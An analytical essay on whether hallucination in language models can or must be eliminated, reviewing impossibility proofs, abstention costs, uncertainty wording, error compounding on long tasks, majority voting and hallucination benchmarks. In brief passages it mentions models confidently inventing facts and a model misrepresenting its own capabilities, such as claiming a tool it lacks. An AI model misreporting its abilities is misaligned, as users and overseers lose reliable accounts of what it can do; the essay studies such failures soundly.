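A model that never generated an unsupported statement couldn't write a novel or propose an untested scientific hypothesis, so anyone who wants powerful AI has reason to keep its ability to invent. Developers need to eliminate invention that readers can't recognise as invention. This doesn't require a hedge in every sentence, because readers who see the word "novel" on a book's cover know to expect invention throughout.

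Historical novelists often add a note saying which characters and events they made up. To write a reliable note, a model would need to keep track of which details came from its sources or training and which it made up. A model that could do this for a novel could probably also warn a lawyer that it had no source for the case Carson v. Haddonfield, without having to become less inventive.

Readers also have to understand what marks a text as fiction, and those conventions change. The Roman historian Tacitus made up battle scenes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this was once normal in histories but now counts against calling a work history. People have had only a few years to form expectations of chatbots, and a single conversation may move from a bedtime story to a question about medicine.

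The signs that a text is fiction can also get lost when someone passes it on. Regular visitors to the fan site that made up *Encanto 2* would have known the film was fictional, but Google's AI overview repeated the idea without that context. Training Google's system to invent less would not have prevented the error.

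## Can hallucination be eliminated at all?

Several researchers have published proofs that language models will always hallucinate. If they are right, and developers must eliminate hallucination before anyone can build powerful AI, then nobody can build it. So anyone who accepts the proofs and still expects powerful AI must reject the claim that hallucination has to be eliminated first.

The argument works only if "eliminate" means the same thing throughout. A proof that no model can be right about everything counts against requiring that a model never make a false statement, but it doesn't affect the pass mark that Hendrycks and colleagues set for AGI, which allows errors on almost 5% of questions.

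### A truth chosen to contradict the model

The broadest proof that hallucination cannot be eliminated is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper replaces the real world with a "formal world", in which a function f gives the one correct output for every input. A model learns from inputs paired with their correct outputs. It hallucinates if, however many pairs it has seen, its output still differs from f's on at least one input. The proof covers any model whose outputs a computer could calculate, whatever its size or design.

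It uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a list of models and a list of questions. One can choose the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **yes** | yes |
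| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Each model gets one question wrong, and the method works for a list of any length. Further training doesn't help, because the list includes every model at every stage of its training. In a variant of the proof, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point. The fifth model, for example, is then wrong about the fifth question and every later one, so it makes infinitely many errors.

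The proof starts with the models and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. It therefore shows that for any model there is some possible truth that the model gets wrong, which rules out any training method that would succeed whatever the truth turned out to be. It doesn't show that every model must be wrong about chemistry, say, or case law. If the right answer to every question were "yes", a model that always said "yes" would never hallucinate.

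In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) object that such a strong definition of hallucination makes impossibility much easier to prove. A model that has seen the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s can't know the next digit if either could follow, so whatever it predicts, some continuation will prove it wrong. The criticism is fair, since few people would say that someone who wrongly predicted a coin toss had hallucinated.

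Xu and colleagues also give more concrete examples, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are 2ⁿ of these, or about a quadrillion when n is 50, and existing models can't produce them all because their computing time grows too slowly with the length of the input. But a model that can't finish the list could say that the list is too long instead of inventing an answer.

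Nothing in the proof is specific to language models. If a computer could in principle calculate what a human mind would answer, then people also hallucinate in the proof's sense, and they are still generally intelligent. Someone who denies that the mind is computable can reject this argument, but would still have to explain why powerful AI must be infallible when people are not.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

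Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument and strengthen it by proving that there is a single truth about which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. No computer could calculate that truth, since a program that did so would be right about it. But they argue that the practical issue is how often users encounter the errors.

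Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and the rest incorrectly makes infinitely many errors, but users get a wrong answer less than once in a million questions.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small, provided the training answers are correct and the training questions come from the same source as users' later questions. The model in their proof is a "rote memorizer", which stores short questions with their answers and returns a blank for anything it hasn't stored. As the data grow, unfamiliar questions become rarer. Suzuki and colleagues compare this with data compression, where engineers accept a scheme that fails on a vast number of possible messages if those messages hardly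 ever occur.

This is a good reply to the diagonal argument, but it doesn't show that developers can make hallucination negligible in practice. The memorizer may need data covering nearly every possible question up to a certain length. "What is language?" has 17 characters, and there are about 4 × 10²⁴ strings of that length made from 26 letters, a space and a question mark. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the memorizer can need a huge amount of data. They also show that no method can do much better in the worst case without assumptions about language, but real languages have regularities that a better method could use.

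The result is also less reassuring for powerful AI than for a help desk, which gets the same questions repeatedly. A system that makes discoveries has to answer questions nobody has answered before, and the memorizer would not answer any of them.

### Avoiding falsehoods or covering every truth

The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues concerns a trade-off between consistency and breadth. Their model sees examples of valid statements and has to generate new ones. Once it has seen enough examples, it is consistent if it generates only valid statements, and it has breadth if it could generate any valid statement it hasn't already seen. A model that only writes "I am a language model" is consistent but has almost no breadth.

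An example with numbers shows why avoiding invalid outputs conflicts with covering all the valid ones. Suppose all even numbers are valid. The odd numbers might all be valid too, or only those up to some limit. So far the model has seen every odd number up to 99 and none above it. If it generates 101, it may be wrong. If it only generates odd numbers it has seen and there is no limit, it will always miss infinitely many valid ones. Generating only even numbers would also avoid errors, but it would leave out every odd number.

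Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no model that writes one token at a time can have both properties in cases like this, where a learner could never work out from valid examples alone exactly which statements are valid. The result holds for most interesting sets of possibilities, and also for models that run code or call other systems. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they don't count miscalculations or errors copied from the training data as hallucinations.

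Powerful AI doesn't obviously need complete breadth, however. An engineer can design a bridge without being able to state every truth about bridges, so it matters how much breadth a consistent model has to give up. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports a result by Kleinberg and Wei that the model has to give up at most half. The result applies to any countable collection of possible languages (one that could be written as a numbered list), such as all the languages that a grammar or computer program can define. For any such collection, some method makes only finitely many errors and still covers half of the valid statements. A method can't guarantee more than half, because it isn't allowed to repeat examples it has been given.

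A guarantee of finitely many errors is weaker than it sounds, since there may be no way to tell when the last error has occurred. Panigrahi and colleagues also study what happens if the errors never stop but stay below a given rate. For any rate, say 10%, they construct a collection from which a method can generate if it errs 10% of the time, but not if it errs less often. In other collections, tolerating more errors doesn't increase breadth. These collections are uncountable, so they probably don't resemble anything a real model has to learn.

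Showing the model invalid statements, labelled as invalid, also avoids the trade-off. In the number example, learning that 101 is invalid would show that the limit is 99. Kalavasis and colleagues say that their theorem is "not a dead end" for this reason. With both valid and invalid examples, consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable collection. They see this as a theoretical argument for post-training with human feedback, in which people reject bad answers. But the guarantee assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, which no team of human graders could provide.

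### A system that declines to answer

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. As a counterexample to the broader claim, they describe a simple system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and do calculations such as 3 + 8, and it says "I don't know" to everything else.

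Xu and colleagues would reply that any system that answers questions outside its training data hallucinates in some formal world. For the calculator, this could be a world in which 3 + 8 is 12, but that is no reason to distrust a calculator in our world. They also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem about individual models doesn't apply if a model can consult outside sources such as databases and search engines, because training examples are then not its only source of information about the truth. They consider it an open question how well such aids would work across real tasks.

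So the argument from impossibility fails as it stands, because developers can eliminate false statements by building a system that declines to answer often enough. One could repair the argument by adding that a powerful system has to answer a wide range of new questions, but the proofs don't show that such a system must hallucinate often enough to matter. The remaining practical question is how many correct answers a model has to withhold to avoid giving false ones.

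### What abstention costs

A model can withhold its doubtful answers only if it can identify them, and calibration isn't enough for this. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so it could avoid the 40% that are wrong only by withholding every answer.

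The model lacks discrimination, which means higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect score is 1, and the model with constant confidence scores 0.5, the same as chance.

To estimate the cost of abstaining, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which a quarter were wrong. They gave the right and wrong answers overlapping confidence scores, modelled on published measurements, and adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated. The AUROC was 0.71. They then withheld the least confident answers until only 5% of all the questions had received a wrong answer. This meant discarding 52% of the right answers. They put the loss at about 28% for an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5% only from 0.95 upwards. For 100 questions,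 the figures work out as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% |
| AUROC 0.71 | 36 | 5 | 59 | 12% |
| AUROC 0.85 | 54 | 5 | 41 | 8% |
| AUROC 0.95 | over 71 | 5 | under 24 | under 7% |

Even when the model withholds more than half of its right answers, about one in eight of the answers it still gives is wrong.

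The 52% comes from the simulation, not from tests of a real model, and the paper doesn't explain how it arrived at the other two figures. They are plausible, though, because if the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the losses come to about 52%, 27% and 7%. On the same assumption, a model that started with 10% of its answers wrong would lose about 22% of its right answers at an AUROC of 0.71. A model that knows more therefore loses a smaller share of its right answers by abstaining, even if it is no better at recognising its errors. But as long as the curves overlap, it can avoid all errors only by never answering.

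Yona and colleagues report that measured AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. The method of Farquhar and colleagues, which checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, averages 0.79. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.68 and 0.72 on biographies. Both GPT models are now old, so the range may understate what current models can do.

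OpenAI's results on SimpleQA also suggest a smaller loss of accuracy, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini but gave only slightly fewer right answers. But the newer model may have known more to begin with, so it may have withheld more right answers than the comparison shows.

Whether discrimination can improve much is uncertain. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may fundamentally lack the information to separate truth from error perfectly. As evidence, they cite errors that models make with high internal confidence, truth detectors that work on one kind of statement but not another, and an experiment in which training models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules didn't carry over to hallucinations. This evidence fits their conjecture, but the same results could also occur because researchers lack good methods.

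Models may contain a representation of truth that researchers haven't yet learned to read. Yona and colleagues think it is worth searching for, but doubt that one representation could cover every obscure fact. If they are wrong, models could abstain when unsure while withholding far fewer correct answers.

### Wording that matches the model's doubt

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should give answers it is unsure of but express its doubt. Suppose it is 60% confident in each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are right. If it abstains, users lose the 60 right answers, and if it states all 100 flatly, users get 40 confident errors. If it says it is unsure, users still get the right answers and know to check the answers they receive.

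They call this faithful uncertainty and measure it by comparing two numbers. One is the model's internal confidence, which they estimate by asking the question repeatedly and counting how many of the answers don't contradict the one given. The other is decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the answer judging only by its wording. In practice, another language model estimates this. An answer is faithful to the extent that the two numbers agree:

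faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

If a response makes several claims, the gap is averaged over them. If 6 out of 10 attempts agree with an answer, the model's confidence is 0.6. Wording that suggests 95% certainty then gives a faithfulness of 0.65, while "probably" might come close to 1. The score can be high even if the answer is wrong, because it compares the wording with the model's confidence rather than with the facts. For this reason, Yona and colleagues think faithfulness is a more achievable goal than perfect discrimination.

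Honest mistakes would remain, such as a common misconception that the model repeats in every attempt. A faithful model will state them with confidence, and only better knowledge can correct them.

Faithful wording also leaves the user with more work. A doctor can follow up a hypothesis with a test, but someone who receives 100 hedged answers, 40 of them wrong, still has to find out which ones are wrong. Hedging is of limited use to software that has to act on an answer without human input.

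### Knowing when to search

Yona and colleagues argue that agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools, still need to know what they don't know even when they can search the web. With search, a model no longer has to store every fact, but it still has to decide when to search and how far to trust the results. An agent that is wrongly confident about a court case may cite it without looking it up. One that can't recognise what it knows will waste time searching for facts it already has, and Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which current search agents do this. An agent also needs some measure of its own confidence when a web page contradicts what it learned in training.

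Fixed rules can do part of this job. A law firm knows in advance that citations are risky, so it can have its software look up every one, however confident the model is. The argument is stronger for open-ended work, where nobody can list all the risky claims beforehand.

### Can developers train models to do this?

Yona and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a version of the faithfulness measure that gives equal weight to each level of confidence. A model whose hedging was unrelated to its confidence would score 0.5. They mention promising work from 2025 on better prompts, further training on examples, and direct changes to a model's internal activity, but give no figures for how much these methods help.

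They also reply to two objections to making this a priority. The first is that it could divert effort from making models more knowledgeable, to which they reply that companies already have strong reasons to do that and that the two goals support each other. The second is that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a model need only flag the particular date or line of code it is unsure of, and that the proposal doesn't apply to creative writing. Flagging only specific details would make hedging less annoying, but a company might still lose customers to a rival whose model sounds certain.

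Training a model to express uncertainty accurately is also difficult, because the example answers are fixed while the model's knowledge changes as it trains. If an example teaches it to say "I don't know" about something it does know, it learns to express doubt that it doesn't have. Post-training also tends to make models overconfident, so the confidence that their wording is supposed to match can stop indicating whether they are right.

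A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions an obscure name. Its answers would look faithful in a test full of obscure names, because its confidence is usually low on those questions. But if a question asked about a famous person's little-known cousin and named only the famous person, the model would state a wrong guess without hedging, just as it would state the famous person's date of birth.

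## Do small errors ruin long tasks?

The main causal argument that hallucination must be eliminated first is about long tasks. Designing a drug or an airliner takes many thousands of steps, and one invented figure early on can spoil everything that depends on it. If a system makes such errors even occasionally, the argument goes, it will hardly ever finish a long project correctly. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way about moon rockets, and LeCun has expressed the argument as a formula.

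### LeCun's formula

Suppose that at each step of an answer, a model has a probability e of making a mistake that takes it outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer with n steps is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

LeCun counts each token as a step, but the formula applies equally well to actions or stages of reasoning. With an error rate of 1%, a model gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and through 1,000 steps almost never:

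| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

LeCun presented the formula at a New York University seminar in September 2025. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, he called the current type of language model "doomed" and said the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

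The same arithmetic can look encouraging. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive that a model with error rate e per step can complete a task of ln(s)/ln(1 − e) steps with probability s. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of single questions, but it makes the achievable task about ten times longer. A defender of LeCun, quoted in the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, objects that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat and would only double the length. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how far developers can keep cutting the error rate.

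The formula assumes that errors are independent and that none can be repaired. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds that it assumes the same error rate at every step. He accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes the systems people use, which often include a checker. He proposes a test but reports no results. LeCun himself conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

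At the same average error rate, many more long runs can finish without an error if errors cluster in a few runs than if they occur independently. Suppose a model errs at 1% of steps on average, but all the errors occur in one run out of ten, where it errs at 10% of steps. Then about 90% of 100-step runs contain no error, compared with 37% if each step had an independent 1% chance of error.

Counting tokens also makes the problem look worse than it is, because a model can phrase the same correct answer in many ways. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that errors do compound when a model writes one token at a time, but that if the text is judged by its meaning, synonyms and paraphrases are harmless and only errors that change the meaning count. How far those errors spread depends on the task. Majumdar expects errors in code to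 stay fairly local and errors in a poem to affect the whole poem.

### Repairing errors

The assumption that no error can be repaired matters more. Imagine a system that is either on track or off track. When it is on track, it goes wrong at 1% of steps. When it is off track, it recovers at 20% of steps. In the long run, it must go wrong as often as it recovers, so if x is the share of time it spends on track,

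0.01x = 0.2(1 − x), which gives x = 0.2/0.21 ≈ 95%

The system is therefore on track about 95% of the time, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000. LeCun's formula gives a 0.004% chance of reaching even step 1,000 without an error. Both figures are correct, because the system goes wrong about nine or ten times in 1,000 steps but usually recovers.

Hallucination is a particular threat to this kind of recovery because the model often doesn't detect the error. An invented court case looks just like a real one, and there is no sign of a mistake as there is when a program crashes. If the chance of recovering at each step falls from 20% to 1%, the system is on track only half the time. At 0.1%, it is on track 9% of the time.

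Some errors also can't be undone. Suppose one in twenty of the system's mistakes is fatal to the task, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database or a lawyer files a brief with a fake citation. The system then gets through 1,000 steps without a fatal mistake about 62% of the time, and through 10,000 steps less than 1% of the time. The chance of success again declines exponentially, as LeCun argued, but the decline now depends only on the rate of errors that nobody can repair, which is about a twentieth of the original error rate.

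Models can repair some of their errors. One reply to LeCun in the discussion of *Contra LeCun* is that a model reasoning step by step can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. LeCun's defender accepted this for factual errors but had another worry. A model is trained on text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text. Once it has stated that a chess queen was captured when it wasn't, it may continue as if the queen were gone and move further from anything in its training data.

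### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested something close to this worry. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one or more words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The models didn't need to plan or recall any facts, and all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet without reasoning first, even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model they tried, which had 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

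The error rate per turn also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so one error makes the next more likely. Very large models handled a long history almost perfectly when it was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors.

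Qwen3 reasoning models did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because training by rewards teaches a model to complete the task rather than continue the pattern, or because removing the reasoning from earlier turns reduces those turns' influence. Showing non-reasoning models only the last few turns also helped. Telling models to check their earlier answers had mixed results, because the checking used up space and introduced arithmetic mistakes.

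In another test, the models had to add up as many numbers as they could in a single turn. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120. If GPT-5's errors had been independent and impossible to correct, its result would imply an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step. These models are more than a year old, so the figures don't measure the current limit.

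Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and a wrong total is an error of execution rather than an invented fact. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests of agents, and estimate that models built on their own earlier mistakes in about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures in the three tests. These estimates depend on their judgement of brief descriptions, but suggest that the problem isn't confined to sums.

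### Taking a vote

If a system can't recognise its errors, it may still be able to outvote them. Suppose three copies of a model each carry out a step, each has a 1% error rate, and the majority decides. A wrong majority requires at least two errors:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

A task of 1,000 steps now succeeds about 74% of the time, up from 0.004%. This gain depends almost entirely on the copies making errors independently, since a vote among copies that share a false belief won't correct it. If even a tenth of each copy's errors are shared by all three, the majority is wrong at about 0.12% of steps and the 1,000-step task succeeds only 29% of the time.

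In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably when its parts sometimes fail at random. He proposed duplicating the parts and taking a majority vote at each stage, which works if the parts fail rarely enough. He assumed that the parts that take the vote can fail too, so the final result can be no more reliable than the last part that handles it. The same caution applies when one language model checks another's work.

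*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that Marcus cites as evidence against language models. The paper used 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering, chose each move. Each copy received the overall strategy, the position of the discs and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next copy.

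For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. The system completed the puzzle without error.

Their formula shows why so few votes were enough. If the right answer has a probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, the probability that it is the first to get k votes ahead is

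pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 99%, requiring a lead of three votes at every step would solve the puzzle only about 34% of the time. Requiring a lead of four raises that to 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a billion-step task would need a lead of six for a 95% chance of success. But if p is below 50%, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Voting fails when most copies are wrong, which may explain why it helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. Their copies were all given the same history, including any errors in it, and the model they used could hardly complete two steps in a turn without reasoning first. Meyerson and colleagues avoided both problems by giving each copy one easy step and no history beyond the previous move.

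Errors weren't fully independent even in the Tower of Hanoi. A few moves were much harder for the model than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Before Meyerson and colleagues filtered out long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than independent errors would produce.

### Why the puzzle was a favourable case

The Tower of Hanoi has fixed rules and a known strategy, both of which the prompt supplied. A few numbers describe the whole position, so one copy of the model can hand over to the next without losing anything important. Each move has a single right answer under that strategy, so the software can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. The experimenters could measure the error rate on sample moves in advance because they knew the answers.

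Preparing a legal case is very different. Nobody can list every step beforehand, and two good arguments may have little in common. The information needed at one step may also be scattered through hundreds of pages. Most importantly, the model may need a fact that it doesn't know and the prompt doesn't contain.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They distinguish execution, or carrying out the steps, from insight, or coming up with the ideas and plans that determine the steps. Their main experiment tested only execution. In a preliminary experiment, they also had models split up the problem themselves, and they report promising results on multiplying large numbers. They say it remains to be seen which important problems can be broken into small enough steps. Their result still refutes the claim that a system built from fallible language models must fail on a long task.

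### How long are the tasks that agents complete?

METR measures progress on longer and more varied work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. To estimate these horizons, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*.

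*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The paper attributes the growth in horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. So models can now recover from some errors that would once have ended a task, which is evidence against the assumption that errors can't be repaired.

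The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that Time Horizon 1.1, METR's 2026 revision, added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. But by May 2026, the longest horizon was already at least 16 hours, and METR warned that even its updated tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

The tasks also come from a narrow range of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that the original ones all involved software engineering or research. A system that makes mistakes probably has an easier time with software than with most work, because running a program exposes many of those mistakes.

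A 50% success rate is of little use to someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, so it matters how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed that METR's results roughly fit a constant rate of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Under that assumption, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have these horizons at higher success rates:

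| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

If Ord is right, an agent that completes day-long tasks half the time is reliable only on very short ones. But an agent can fail at a constant rate and still repair most of its mistakes, as the imaginary system whose mistakes were fatal one time in twenty would.

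The lower rows of the table are also far from anything METR has measured. Eight attempts at each task are too few to distinguish a 99% success rate from a 99.9% one, and a few badly designed tasks would hide the difference. Ord's model is a reasonable guide to the gap between 50% and 80%, but its predictions for very high reliability are speculative.

### Do agents succeed every time?

An agent with an average success rate of 80% might complete the same four tasks out of five every time, or it might complete any given task four times out of five. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference, among others, in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions.

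Accuracy rose considerably from older to newer models, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could complete a task often did not do so consistently. Some also failed when the experimenters rephrased the instructions, though most handled simulated technical faults well. The newer models' stated confidence matched their average success rate better, but on the assistant tasks it was no better at distinguishing successful attempts from failed ones, which an agent must do to ask for help at the right times.

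The slow progress in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found doesn't show that agents are failing as often as before. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, they score its consistency on that task as (2p − 1)². An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score of 1, and its score falls to 0 if it improves until it succeeds half the time. The researchers designed the measure to be independent of ability, which is useful for predicting behaviour. The study was also limited to two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each.

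Inconsistency can even help if someone combines several attempts. If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at every task, a majority vote of three attempts is right about 90% of the time, provided the errors are independent and the answers can be compared. If it always fails the same fifth of tasks, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. Voting doesn't help an agent that acts only once. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

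### How low does the error rate have to be?

LeCun's formula can be turned round to give the highest error rate that a task allows. Errors that someone repairs in time don't count, and neither do errors that make no difference to the result:

| Steps in the task | For a 50% chance of success | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 error in 145 steps | 1 in 950 | 1 in 10,000 |
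| 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million | 1 in 100 million |

A model that invents a few facts in every hundred falls far short of these error rates on its own. But none of the rates is zero, and a system can reach them even if its model sometimes hallucinates. If the model makes an error at 1% of steps and some form of correction removes 99 of every 100 errors, the remaining error rate is 1 in 10,000 steps, which gives about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

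Long tasks require a low rate of uncorrected errors, which is a weaker condition than eliminating hallucination. A system that hallucinates can still meet it if a check catches each error before the damage is permanent and doesn't repeat the same mistake. If every copy of a model has learned the same wrong birthday, a vote among the copies can't correct it. The system needs a source outside the model, such as a birth certificate.

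## Have AI systems become more capable while still hallucinating?

AI systems kept improving before developers had dealt with hallucination, even though long tasks need a low rate of uncorrected errors. OpenAI's models became more capable between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, yet when they didn't get a question right on one demanding test, they still gave a wrong answer more than 80% of the time, rather than, for example, declining to answer. That rate then fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra, and Google's newest models have even lower rates. These percentages are easy to misread because tests of hallucination count different things.

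### How testers measure hallucination

One kind of test asks short factual questions and doesn't let the model look anything up. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* contains 6,000 such questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, science, the humanities and software engineering. A language model wrote them from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, keeps the original definition of the hallucination rate:

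hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly answered + declined)

Right answers don't appear in the formula. The rate is the share of questions the model didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than declining or answering in part. A rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the model's answers are wrong, and the rate can rise while the model makes fewer errors:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
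|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Newer model | 80 | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The newer model in this invented example makes fewer false statements, but it guesses more often when it doesn't know the answer. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can calculate a model's hallucination rate from its accuracy and net score. Models could in principle have memorised the public questions, but across 86 models the scores on public and private questions were almost identical.

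A second kind of test supplies a text and checks whether the model's summary is faithful to it. The best known is Vectara's leaderboard. An article in Communications of the ACM reported hallucination rates of 2.5% to 8.5% for popular models on an early version, and cited Stanford research that found rates of 69% to 88% on legal questions. A gap is to be expected, because a summarisation test supplies the facts, while the legal questions require the model to recall case law. By late 2025, according to The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals*, the lowest rate on Vectara's test was about 0.6%. Vectara has since moved to a larger and harder set of documents, so a higher rate on the new leaderboard wouldn't mean that models had got worse.

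Developers also test their models on prompts that resemble real use. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* summarises OpenAI's results on thousands of prompts meant to mirror ChatGPT conversations, with another model checking the answers against the web:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
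| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns differ mainly because a response contains many claims. If each claim has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, a response with seven or eight claims contains an error about 6% of the time. The headline's 40% reduction is relative to GPT-5.1, and responses with a major error fell by only about a fifth relative to GPT-5. All these rates are far below those on AA-Omniscience, probably because most people ask ChatGPT easier questions than those on an expert quiz.

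A developer's own figures can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the new model a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found from archived copies of the page that the two figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed back. OpenAI told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and set-ups. That may be true, but a two-point difference is about half of Astra's score. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation barely describes the test and doesn't say how many questions it has.

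The 12.2% and 4.2% figures may not come from a test of knowledge. The announcement says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio between the two figures. If they come from that evaluation, the 4.2% refers to errors such as claiming to have a tool the model lacks, and doesn't measure how often it invents a court case.

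### The record since late 2025

AA-Omniscience gives the longest comparable record. Two of the rates below are calculated from accuracy and net scores.

| Developer | Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | about 86% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 51% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 88% |
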